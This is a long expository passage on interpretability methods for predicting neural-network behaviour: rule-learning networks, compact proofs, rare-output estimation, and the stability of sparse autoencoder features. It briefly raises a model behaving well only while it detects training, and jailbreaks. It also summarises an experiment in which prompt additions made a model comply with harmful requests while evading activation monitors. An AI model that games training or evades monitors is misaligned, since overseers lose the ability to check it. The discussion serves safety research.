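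In the question-forming networks, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 networks remained perfect on familiar ones. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the parentheses task as proof that a reversal can happen, not as a general result.

### A check that mattered only on new strings

On the unfamiliar strings, 18 networks answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening parenthesis and "false" if it was a closing one, a behavior that neither rule describes. All 18 had a single layer and no weight decay, and they made up 60 per cent of the networks trained that way.

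The networks could not have been relying on the first symbol alone for familiar strings, because they scored at least 99 per cent and that rule would have scored about 75 per cent. Every properly nested string begins with an opening parenthesis, but so do about half of the strings with unequal totals.

Li and colleagues suggest that the first-symbol check is a vestigial circuit that was useful early in training, and that the network later learned to override it on familiar strings. Other single-layer networks appeared to use the check for a time before they settled on counting. None of the single-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up with the check, perhaps because weight decay removes circuits that no longer reduce errors.

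A single rule could describe the behaviour of these 18 networks, with no switch between rules. Suppose a network answers "true" when the totals are equal and the first symbol is an opening parenthesis. It gets every familiar string right, because the second condition never changes the answer on those strings. The unfamiliar strings all have equal totals, so the first symbol determines the answer. The network could have been checking the first symbol all along, just as a network could depend on a corner pixel that happens to be red in every training photograph.

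On either description, ordinary tests on familiar strings could not have detected the check, and their results would have fit an account of these networks as simple counters. A researcher could have predicted the behaviour by finding the check inside the network and working out what it would do when the totals were equal.

### Can a sign replace a mechanism?

Realists in the philosophy of science think a successful theory describes things that exist, such as atoms, even when nobody can observe them directly, while instrumentalists think a theory is a tool for predicting observations. Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They treat hierarchical structure as part of a model for predicting a network's behaviour, and think it is enough to infer that structure from its traces. They compare their approach to genetics, where studies have linked red hair to people's tolerance of painkillers,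 although the hair itself does not affect how painkillers work.

The example of red hair arguably suits the realist better. Variants of a gene called MC1R make hair red and also seem to alter responses to pain and to some drugs. This common cause explains why red hair is a sign of those responses, and why dyeing the hair brown would not change how a painkiller works, much as ablating the heads left the question-forming networks unchanged. Knowing the cause also lets us predict that the sign will mislead when a person has dyed brown hair red.

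A realist can likewise say that hierarchical heads predict the nesting rule because training produces both, even when the heads do not carry out the rule. But depth and weight decay cannot be the whole common cause. Among networks that shared both settings but differed in which rule they followed, those with hierarchical heads still tended to reject more of the unfamiliar strings. The link between the heads and the rule must also depend on chance differences between training runs.

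One candidate is the network's running difference between the number of opened and closed parentheses. Hierarchical heads never occurred in the first layer, and a head cannot mark violations unless an earlier part of the network has computed this difference. A network that has computed it could also use it to reject a string without relying on those heads. This is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it by reading the difference with a probe and then swapping it between strings.

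Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, had earlier found a sign that could hardly be a mechanism. They studied the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. Any two copies gave the same label to 93 per cent of the familiar examples on average, but they differed greatly in how far they relied on shared words. Juneja and colleagues blended the weights of two copies, A and B, in varying proportions:

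blended weights = α × (weights of A) + (1 − α) × (weights of B), with α between 0 and 1

They then measured the error of each blend on familiar examples. If the error stays low for every value of α, the copies lie in the same basin, a connected region of weights that work well. If the error rises in between, there is a barrier. There was little or no barrier between copies that relied heavily on shared words, or between copies that relied on them less, but there were barriers between the two groups. Clustering the copies by these barriers gave a useful prediction of their scores on the unfamiliar sentences.

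*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the divisions by basin and by performance as essentially the same. Juneja and colleagues make a weaker claim, since in their results the basins account for only some of the low scores, and copies near the boundary behave in an intermediate way. The clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on familiar examples.

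Even so, a barrier between two copies of BERT indicates where training took them and plays no part when either copy processes a sentence. On a related task, recognising duplicate questions, networks near the centre of a basin moved further into it as training continued. An early accident of training could therefore determine both the basin a network ends up in and the shortcut it uses, which is the kind of common cause the realist has in mind.

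A sign can support a prediction without being the mechanism, as the instrumentalist says. But Li and colleagues could measure how reliable a hierarchical head is as a sign only because they had trained hundreds of networks and tested them on unfamiliar inputs. Similarly, the red wire in the sealed calculators was useful evidence because somebody had already tested other calculators. A developer with one very large model has no such collection to sample. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that single heads are likely to matter less in larger models.

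Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, argue that prediction is necessary for understanding but not sufficient, since one could fit a curve to past training runs without knowing what drives it. Naomi Saphra co-wrote both this paper and the one by Li and colleagues. As an example of scientific prediction, Biderman and colleagues describe how Charles Darwin, after seeing an orchid from Madagascar with nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, inferred in 1862 that the island must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach it. Naturalists found the moth four decades later. Darwin relied on knowing that something had to pollinate the flower, and had no sample of similar orchids and moths from which to calculate a percentage.

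### Choosing the rule through the training data

If training produces both the internal structure and the rule, then changing the training data should change them. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) found that changing the data strongly affected the rule in the question-forming task. They trained networks on questions that fit both rules, along with statements to copy. In some statements, another clause interrupted the main clause, as "who doesn't sing" does in the sentence about the unicorn. None of 50 networks learned the correct rule for questions when no statements were interrupted, but most did when all of them were.

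Networks trained on mixed data were less predictable. Some ended up following one rule on every unfamiliar sentence, while others switched between the rules throughout training. Accuracy on familiar sentences was steady in all of them.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to choose the data by calculation. Their starting point is a result about Bayesian learning, in which every possible setting of the weights has a probability that depends on how well it fits the data. For two solutions A and B, the odds are roughly

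log(odds of A against B) ≈ n(L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) log n

where n is the number of training examples and L is a solution's average error. The quantity λ, the local learning coefficient, measures how precisely the weights have to be set for the solution to work. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the first term is zero and the one with the lower λ is more probable. For example, with 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 in λ gives odds of 100 to 1. Networks do not learn by Bayesian calculation, so Wang and Murfet have to assume that ordinary training tends to favour the same solutions, for which there is some evidence but no proof.

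Wang and Murfet first used the approach to alter a known structure, induction heads, which are attention heads that help a language model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. They took measurements on a model with three million weights to identify the training words most closely connected with these heads. Ignoring those words in training almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Counting the words four times made the heads form sooner and often produced three heads instead of one or two.

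For the parentheses task of Li and colleagues, they then estimated how each training string affects λ for the counting solution and for the nesting solution. They used these estimates to choose two types of string to add to the training data. Both rules reject all the added strings, so the new data still gave no direct evidence for either rule over the other.

| Training data | Example of an added string | Average share of unfamiliar strings rejected by 100 networks |
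|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 31.0% |
| With "almost nested" strings, which are valid apart from two extra closing parentheses at the end | `(())))` | 0.4% |
| With "almost equal" strings, whose totals differ by two and which spend more positions in violation than above balance | `))()` | 49.7% |

As planned, the almost nested strings raised λ for the nesting solution and hardly changed it for the counting solution, and all 100 networks learned to count. The almost equal strings also shifted the networks in the intended direction, but λ fell for both solutions, and further for nesting, when Wang and Murfet had expected it to rise for counting. They suggest that the theory, which strictly applies to tiny changes in the data, may be a poor approximation for changes of this size. Correctly predicting the outcome was therefore not good evidence that they had understood the mechanism. They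 discovered the error only because they had measured λ as well as the networks' behaviour.

These experiments support the realist's claim that training data shapes both structure and rule. But λ describes a whole solution, so we can't tell from the parentheses results whether the data changed the heads and the rule together. Counting hierarchical heads in the retrained networks would test this directly. If the heads and the nesting rule have a common cause in training, such heads should be rare in the 100 networks that learned to count. If they were as common as before, someone who used them to predict the rule would wrongly predict nesting for many of these networks.

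## Calculating untested behaviour from the weights

Li and colleagues trained hundreds of networks to learn how well a hierarchical head predicts which rule a network follows. But a developer can find out what one network will do with a particular string of parentheses by running the network on that string. The developer can also read every weight of a trained network, and the weights and the input determine the output, apart from any random choice the developer adds at the end. Why predict a network's behaviour from its structure instead of observing it?

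One reason to calculate behaviour from the weights is that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied small language models with a vocabulary of 48,262 words and parts of words. That vocabulary allows about 5 × 10⁹³ different inputs of length 20, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

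Developers can therefore test only a sample of inputs, and a sample reveals little about rare outputs. If a network gives a dangerous output on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding one, but a billion uses have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Jailbreaks can also make a rare type of input common, because people share the ones that work.

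Testers cannot construct some situations. Wu and Hilton discuss the possibility that a model behaves well only while there are signs that it is in training. To see how it behaves when those signs are absent, testers would have to remove every one of them without knowing what they were.

Having the weights does not by itself solve these problems. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, gives the example of GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI. He can run it to measure how often it solves random maths problems, but he cannot work out the rate by analysing how the model works. He lacks a description of the structure that is short enough to reason with. For instance, someone who knows that a program adds two numbers can tell, without testing any pairs, that two odd numbers will always give an even answer.

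### A guarantee for a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used descriptions of this kind to prove how accurate a network is. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had about 8,300 weights and a single attention head. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

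All the networks worked in much the same way. The attention the head gives a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and the head copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive. The network then outputs the number with the highest score. If the input is 62, 62, 63 and 62, the 63 receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 per cent, of the attention, slightly more than the three 62s together. If the input is 10, 20, 40 and 30, almost all the attention goes to the 40.

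This description leaves out some small effects. The position of a number slightly changes how much attention it receives, and the last number also affects the output by a path that bypasses the head. Wherever their proofs do not calculate an effect exactly, Gross and colleagues assume it is as harmful as it could be.

Each proof combines a program that calculates a figure from a network's weights with a mathematical argument that, for any network with the same design, this figure never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A mistaken description of the network can therefore make the guarantee uselessly low, but not false.

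The simplest such program runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Gross and colleagues chose lists of four numbers because they could not feasibly check longer lists this way. There are more than a billion billion possible lists of ten.

A much shorter proof uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. Suppose the input is 5, 12, 40 and 7. If the network is right when the first two numbers are both 5, and also when they are both 12, then roughly speaking it is also right when they are 5 and 12. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last and one other.

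Taking the worst case for different parts of the network separately makes proofs even shorter and saves work, but the results can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total effect is always zero, but taking the worst case for each part means using y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, which leads to the conclusion that the score could fall by 10. Gross and colleagues reduced this pessimism by splitting some effects into an average and small deviations from it, and calculating the average together with the other part.

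| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Take worst cases separately, after splitting off averages | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Take worst cases separately, without splitting | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the arithmetic further quickly weakens the guarantee. Even the second proof is loose in one respect, since it allows for nearly 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks made about 13,000 on average.

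The guarantee also depended on how accurately the proof described the network. Some proofs treat the head's attention as depending only on the size of each number. These proofs generally gave higher guarantees for networks in which size did dominate, even when the proofs were equally long. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation, by how tight a bound it supports and how short the proof is. This might help researchers choose between rival explanations like the ones Méloux and colleagues found, if they lead to different bounds.

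Small errors are the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Four matrices, or grids of numbers, determine the head's attention. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the guarantee became useless, although the real combined error was small. This problem can arise in many more places in a network with many layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to give up guarantees and estimate typical behaviour instead.

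### Outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton worked on estimates of this kind for ARC, which also funded the work on compact proofs. They fed several types of random string, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code, to three language models with one, two and four layers. For each type, they wanted to know how often a model would choose a particular word as the most likely to come next.

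To check the estimates later, the researchers first ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings of each type. They then picked words that the model produced at rates between one in 100,000 strings and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found no cases.

Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the rare word. They draw strings from an altered distribution that favours such inputs, then correct for the alteration:

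probability = average of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1{the model chooses the word on x}, over strings x drawn from q

Here p(x) is the string's original probability and q(x) its altered one. Suppose the model chooses the word only when two particular tokens appear in certain places, and each has a probability of 1/1,000. The word's true probability is then one in a million. If the search raises each token's probability to 1/10, one string in 100 will produce the word. Each of these strings counts as 1/10,000, because p/q is 1/100 for each of the two tokens. The estimate is 1/100 × 1/10,000, which is still one in a million, but it is now based on hundreds of cases.

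The other two methods model the activations, so they do not need to find a single case. The better one records the final activations on a sample of strings and splits each set of activations into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real observations into more than four billion artificial ones. If the word requires an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 10,000 strings, the sample will contain six or seven examples of each but probably none of the two together. The artificial combinations will include about 43 with both values, which gives the correct probability of one in 100 million if the parts really are independent.

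Both search methods beat this one. The remaining method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the word's score and the highest score, and did barely better than giving the same estimate for every word. The search that adjusts each position separately did best on the smaller models, while the search that changes one token at a time and accounts for how tokens interact did best on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because these interactions matter more in larger models.

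*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a reason for the activation method's weakness. The method's two parts are uncorrelated in the sample, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Language models also produce occasional extreme activations, and together these problems make the method overestimate the probability of rare events. The search methods often find no triggering input for the rarest words, so their estimate is zero. The paper proposes reaching a rare event through a series of less rare ones and multiplying the probabilities. Four stages with a probability of 1/100 each would give an estimate of one in 100 million.

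Searching can also fail in principle. SHA-256 is a standard cryptographic function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 binary digits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but because the function behaves as if it were random, we can estimate that a random input has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of producing it. Wu and Hilton use this example to explain why they still want to improve the activation methods. A network might likewise have a dangerous output whose trigger no search could find.

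### Estimates without running the network

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since concentrated on calculating a network's average output from its weights. Its 2025 paper *Competing with sampling* contrasts this with sampling, using the example of a network that reads n binary digits. A tester tries 100 inputs and gets the output 1 every time. Someone who reasons from the sample will estimate an average output of 1. Suppose that a rough analysis of the structure suggests an average of 0 and gives no reason to connect the tested inputs with the others. A method that ARC would call mechanistic then adjusts for only the 100 known cases and estimates 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20 digits.

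That estimate would be terrible if the network always outputs 1. ARC answers that there must be a reason the network always outputs 1, and that the estimate should change when someone finds that reason, not when the tester sees more 1s. ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, a mechanistic method with a suitable explanation of the weights can be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computing.

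In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) tested this on multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks without attention heads. For example, suppose one neuron calculates 3x₁ + 4x₂ and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their weighted sum follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A tester would need about 85,000 random inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

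Deeper in a network, the quantities no longer follow exact bell curves and are no longer independent. Wu and colleagues therefore track their averages, how they vary together and, if necessary, further measures of how far they depart from bell curves. They update these figures layer by layer through to the output, without running the network on any inputs.

They tried the method on networks with 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, its squared error was about 1,000 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, and about 330,000 weights, it was 10 to 100 times lower. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The comparison somewhat favours the method because it counts arithmetic operations rather than running time, and the current program spends most of its time on operations that make up only a small share of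 that count.

The method did especially well with rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last step so that the output was 1 if a certain quantity exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. Using only as much arithmetic as 5,695 random samples would need, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30 per cent. That many samples would usually have included no cases where the output was 1.

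However, all these networks were untrained, with random weights. Training gives the weights structure that the calculation does not take into account, and Wu and colleagues do not expect the method to work well on a trained network without major changes. Even tiny trained networks remain very difficult to analyse. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to a summary on another site, 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC must be using a demanding standard of understanding, since Gross and colleagues proved a good bound for trained networks with 8,300 weights.

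ARC has also launched a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve the estimates for random networks. AIcrowd, which is running the contest with ARC, says the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks, a goal it calls "remarkably hard". Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

Part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan is to watch a network during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a reason from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would reveal no more than running the network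 would.

### What a calculation covers

A tester who projects from a sample assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. The proofs about the largest of four numbers do not need this assumption because they account for every input. They do rely on computers doing arithmetic correctly, just as the derivation for the sealed calculators relied on their transistors working correctly.

A proof covers only the inputs and the property it specifies. The guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy applies when every list of four numbers is equally likely. If users mostly entered lists from the remaining 4.7 per cent, the network could be wrong nearly every time without contradicting the proof. Gross and colleagues could repeat the calculation for a different mix of inputs if they knew the mix.

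The property also needs an exact definition, which is easy to give for "the largest number" and very hard for "harmful advice". Wu and Hilton suggest defining the property by another model's verdict, so that a program would count as buggy if GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it contained bugs. Any calculation using this definition would apply to GPT-4's verdicts, including the mistaken ones.

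Estimates depend on further assumptions, above all that certain quantities are independent. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an output that is catastrophic only if three separate conditions hold. If each holds for one input in a million and they are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Researchers could reach this figure with about three million tests, whereas finding a catastrophic output by sampling would take about 10¹⁸. But if one input in a billion has a feature that makes all three conditions true, the real probability is a billion times higher than the estimate, and three million tests would almost certainly not include such an input.

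Researchers therefore gain little by assuming independence only because they saw no connection in a sample, since they would still be projecting from observed inputs. ARC rejects such projection too. By its standard, even a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs is no basis for assuming that they are correlated on others. A fact about the weights could justify assuming independence, such as that the three conditions depend on different parts of an input and that those parts vary independently.

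ARC acknowledges that its independence assumptions may be false. It holds that whenever one fails, there is an explanation that researchers could add to the calculation. Even if this is true, it does not help someone who has not found the explanation and has no sign that anything is wrong.

Developers have to sample real requests to the model, because no analysis of a chatbot's weights can show how many people will ask it for help with homework and how many for advice about relationships. Alignment Research Center accepts this sampling but refuses to judge the model by a sample of its answers. Training has selected the weights to produce answers that look good to people, possibly including deceptive ones, whereas nothing has selected people's requests for that purpose. This seems reasonable for ordinary users. It is less convincing for people looking for a jailbreak, because they choose their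 requests to produce the outputs that the developer wants to rule out.

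## Whether a mechanism stays the same across inputs, training and models

A network's weights stay fixed after training, but different inputs can activate different parts of it. Developers also retrain their models and replace them with larger ones. In the Malaysian village, an accurate account of the old economy gave wrong predictions once farmers could grow two crops a year. An account of a network can become outdated in the same way, so anyone using it to predict behaviour needs to know which changes would make it inaccurate.

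### Features found on one kind of text

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features, can find only what appears in the activations they are trained on. Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a harmful request. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Connor Kissane and colleagues looked for this direction with an autoencoder trained on the activations of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, as it processed web text. No small set of the autoencoder's features added up to the refusal direction, and the feature most closely related to refusal was coarse and steered the model less well than the direction did. When they trained an autoencoder on the same model's activations from chat data, a few features came closer to reproducing the direction,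 and the refusal feature steered the model better.

The refusal direction was in the model all along. Web text probably contains few requests that a chatbot would refuse, so an autoencoder with a limited number of features gains little by using some of them for refusal. Someone with only the first autoencoder's list of features might have concluded that the model had no specific mechanism for refusing.

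Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a theory that would explain this. They start from the hypothesis that a model represents an input x as a sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each a is a fixed direction, and each z measures how strongly one feature, such as a mention of cats, is present in x. Only a few z values are above zero for any one input. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an autoencoder too small to represent every feature will still recover the most common ones in its training data. A larger autoencoder should keep those and add rarer ones, and autoencoders trained on different texts should recover the same features where those are common in both texts.

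These predictions were tested on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Two features counted as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features. Between autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which activations vary most, at most 15 per cent matched, and typically 1 per cent.

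Peng and colleagues found that 41 to 74 per cent of the features in one autoencoder had no match in another trained on different text. The matches among the remaining features are good evidence that many features belong to the model and not just to the text. They did not test models that generate text, such as the one in the refusal study.

### Compensation after ablation

Interventions can themselves change which components matter. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues measured this in Chinchilla 7B, a language model with seven billion weights, as it recalled facts. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is what it contributes straight to the score of the answer, with its total effect, which is how far the score falls when they ablate the layer and let the later layers respond. Suppose a layer adds 10 points to the score for "Paris", but ablating it lowers the score by only 3. The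 later layers have made up the other 7, so

compensation = (direct effect − total effect) ÷ direct effect = (10 − 3) ÷ 10 = 70%

That is about the typical figure McGrath and colleagues found. The compensation arose even though the developers had not used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups.

Some compensation occurs without backup components, because transformers rescale their activations to a standard size before producing an output. Removing one contribution therefore enlarges whatever remains. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda reported in 2024 that this accounts for part of the compensation. The amount of compensation also varies between prompts, so an average figure such as 70 per cent is a poor correction for any single prompt.

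This matters most to a developer who wants to remove a dangerous ability by deleting the component responsible for it. Other components may restore the ability on some inputs but not others, and tests on familiar inputs may not show which ones, as with the parentheses networks of Li and colleagues.

### Different activations, same behaviour

Critics argue from results like these that mechanistic interpretability assumes a fixed substrate, meaning that a behaviour depends on particular components or activations that researchers can find once and then monitor. Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different arrangements can carry it out, as a pendulum and a quartz crystal can both keep time. If harmful behaviour in a network is multiply realisable, finding one arrangement that produces it gives little assurance about the others.

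The critics also cite a 2024 experiment by Luke Bailey and colleagues on monitors that detect harmful outputs from a model's activations. They searched for additions to a prompt that would make the model comply with a harmful request while keeping its activations harmless-looking. The monitors missed nearly all of these attacks, and the model still complied more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeatedly retrained a monitor on every attack so far and searched for a new one. The attacks were still succeeding after 70 rounds. In these rounds the attacker altered the numbers that represent words inside the model, which an ordinary user cannot do.

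The experiment is strong evidence against relying on such monitors when someone is trying to evade them, but weaker evidence against mechanistic explanation in general. A monitor only has to separate harmful from harmless examples in its training data, so it may depend on a correlation that an attacker can break. The model's weights were the same in every round, and someone who could trace the whole calculation from prompt to output would have predicted that the model would comply. But nobody can yet do this for a language model of any size, so the criticism still applies in practice.

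Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same, which may require a more abstract description. For example, pendulum clocks and quartz clocks both count regular oscillations. The more abstract description covers more cases but may predict less about each. To predict that a clock will keep poor time on a rolling ship, we need to know that it has a pendulum, not just that it counts oscillations.

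### One model, many autoencoders

Researchers can retrain the autoencoder, the language model or both. If they retrain only the autoencoder, the language model's mechanisms do not change, so any new features describe the same activations differently.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. An autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting each feature and another for writing it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it was matched to the same feature in the other autoencoder on both sets of weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, 42 per cent of features were shared, compared with 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder was much larger.

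The share of features found by only one autoencoder fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. When Paulo and Belrose had trained nine on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had convincing descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but does not give a complete list of the features the model uses.

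Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated, for each feature,

reappearance rate = (number of other autoencoders with a matching feature) ÷ 95

The average was about 0.75. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing at least 95 per cent of the time, while about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing at most 5 per cent of the time. Part of the difference from the earlier study may arise because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the weights that write features back. They also used fewer features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as the number of features grows.

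Silencing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than silencing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features more often responded to word fragments and punctuation. An older autoencoder design produced almost no unstable features, but it reproduced the original activations less accurately.

Even the unstable features from one autoencoder spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, although the individual directions differed. A subspace is the set of points that can be reached by combining certain directions, and different directions can produce the same set. For example, one surveyor might describe positions in a flat field by distances north and east, and another by distances north-east and north-west. They have no direction in common, but either pair is enough to reach every point in the field.

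Gerasimov and colleagues checked that this could happen by generating synthetic data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

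The stable features largely disappeared when the main experiment was repeated on a GPT-2 with random weights. Checking whether features reappear can therefore distinguish a trained network from a random one, which the average description scores of Heap and colleagues could not do.

An autoencoder can score well on other tests even if few of its features reappear in another autoencoder. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared each with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or parts of words). For the language model Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of its features strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29 per cent did.

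In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from a single autoencoder which features would reappear in others, because training dozens of them takes a lot of compute. Six simple measurements together gave an AUC-ROC of 0.869, compared with 0.610 for how often a feature is active. The best single measurement was crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours, which scored 0.816. Crowded features were more stable. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. The scores leave out features that reappeared in only some of the other autoencoders, and those features are probably the hardest to classify.

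A predictor fitted to a Pythia model with 70 million weights scored 0.819 on one with 410 million, nearly matching the 0.831 of a predictor fitted to the larger model. It scored 0.414 on GPT-2, which is worse than guessing, because one of the six measurements varied 142 times as much in GPT-2 and outweighed the others. After Lim and colleagues rescaled the measurements for GPT-2, the score rose to 0.772, so the relationship had largely carried over despite the difference in scale.

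### When two models have the same circuit

Retraining the language model is a bigger change because it can alter the mechanisms themselves. It also makes "the same circuit" harder to define. Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so the third head in a layer of one model may not correspond to the third head in the same layer of another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which components of different models can correspond.

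| Type of correspondence | What the components have in common |
|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They lie in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region of the possible weights or activations |

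Trott treats function as the minimum requirement. The other types are extra evidence, and a claim about a new model should specify which of them it covers.

As a test, Trott examined heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine copies of each of four Pythia models with between 14 and 410 million weights. The copies of each model differed in their random seeds. For a sentence of n tokens, the score for a head is

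score = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that goes from token i to the one before it. At all four sizes, heads with high scores emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, for instance, they tended to form in layer 3 in some copies and layer 4 in others. Larger models formed them slightly earlier and reached higher scores.

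The growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These correlations may exaggerate the similarity, because any two curves that rise once and then level off will be strongly correlated. Trott measured where the heads attend but not how they affect the output.

In 2024, Curt Tigges and colleagues followed several circuits through the training of Pythia models and found that they developed similarly in models of different sizes. The general procedure stayed fairly constant even when different heads took over parts of it. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-2 answers questions about the colours of objects with much of the same circuit it uses for IOI, the task of finding the name that appears only once. Hu and colleagues cite both results as evidence that procedures are more stable than the components that carry them out.

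But networks do not always learn the same procedure. The parentheses networks learned different rules from the same training strings, including some networks with the same design and settings. The Pythia models have similar designs and the same training data, so agreement among them is weak evidence about a model from another developer. Researchers still have to check whether the new model has the circuit, which brings back a mild form of the extrapolator's circle. Earlier findings can make that check easier by suggesting what to look for and roughly when in training it should form.

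### Is the induction head a real kind?

Chris Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that if features and circuits recur widely enough, researchers could compile a sort of periodic table of them. Induction heads, which continue repeated phrases, are a promising candidate for such a table. If a model splits "Mendeleev" into "Mend", "ele" and "ev", then when "Mend" appears a second time, two heads work together to predict "ele".

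1. **A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position.** The position of the first "ele" now holds a record that "Mend" came before it.
2. **The induction head, in a later layer, attends to positions with a matching record.** At the second "Mend", it attends to the first "ele" and makes "ele" more likely as the next token.

A common test for induction heads is to give a model the same string of random tokens twice in a row and measure how much attention each head gives to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current one. A class of heads that shared only a high score on this test would be a nominal kind. If every string were 50 tokens long, a head that always attended 49 positions back would score high without comparing any tokens. Varying the length of the strings would lower its score.

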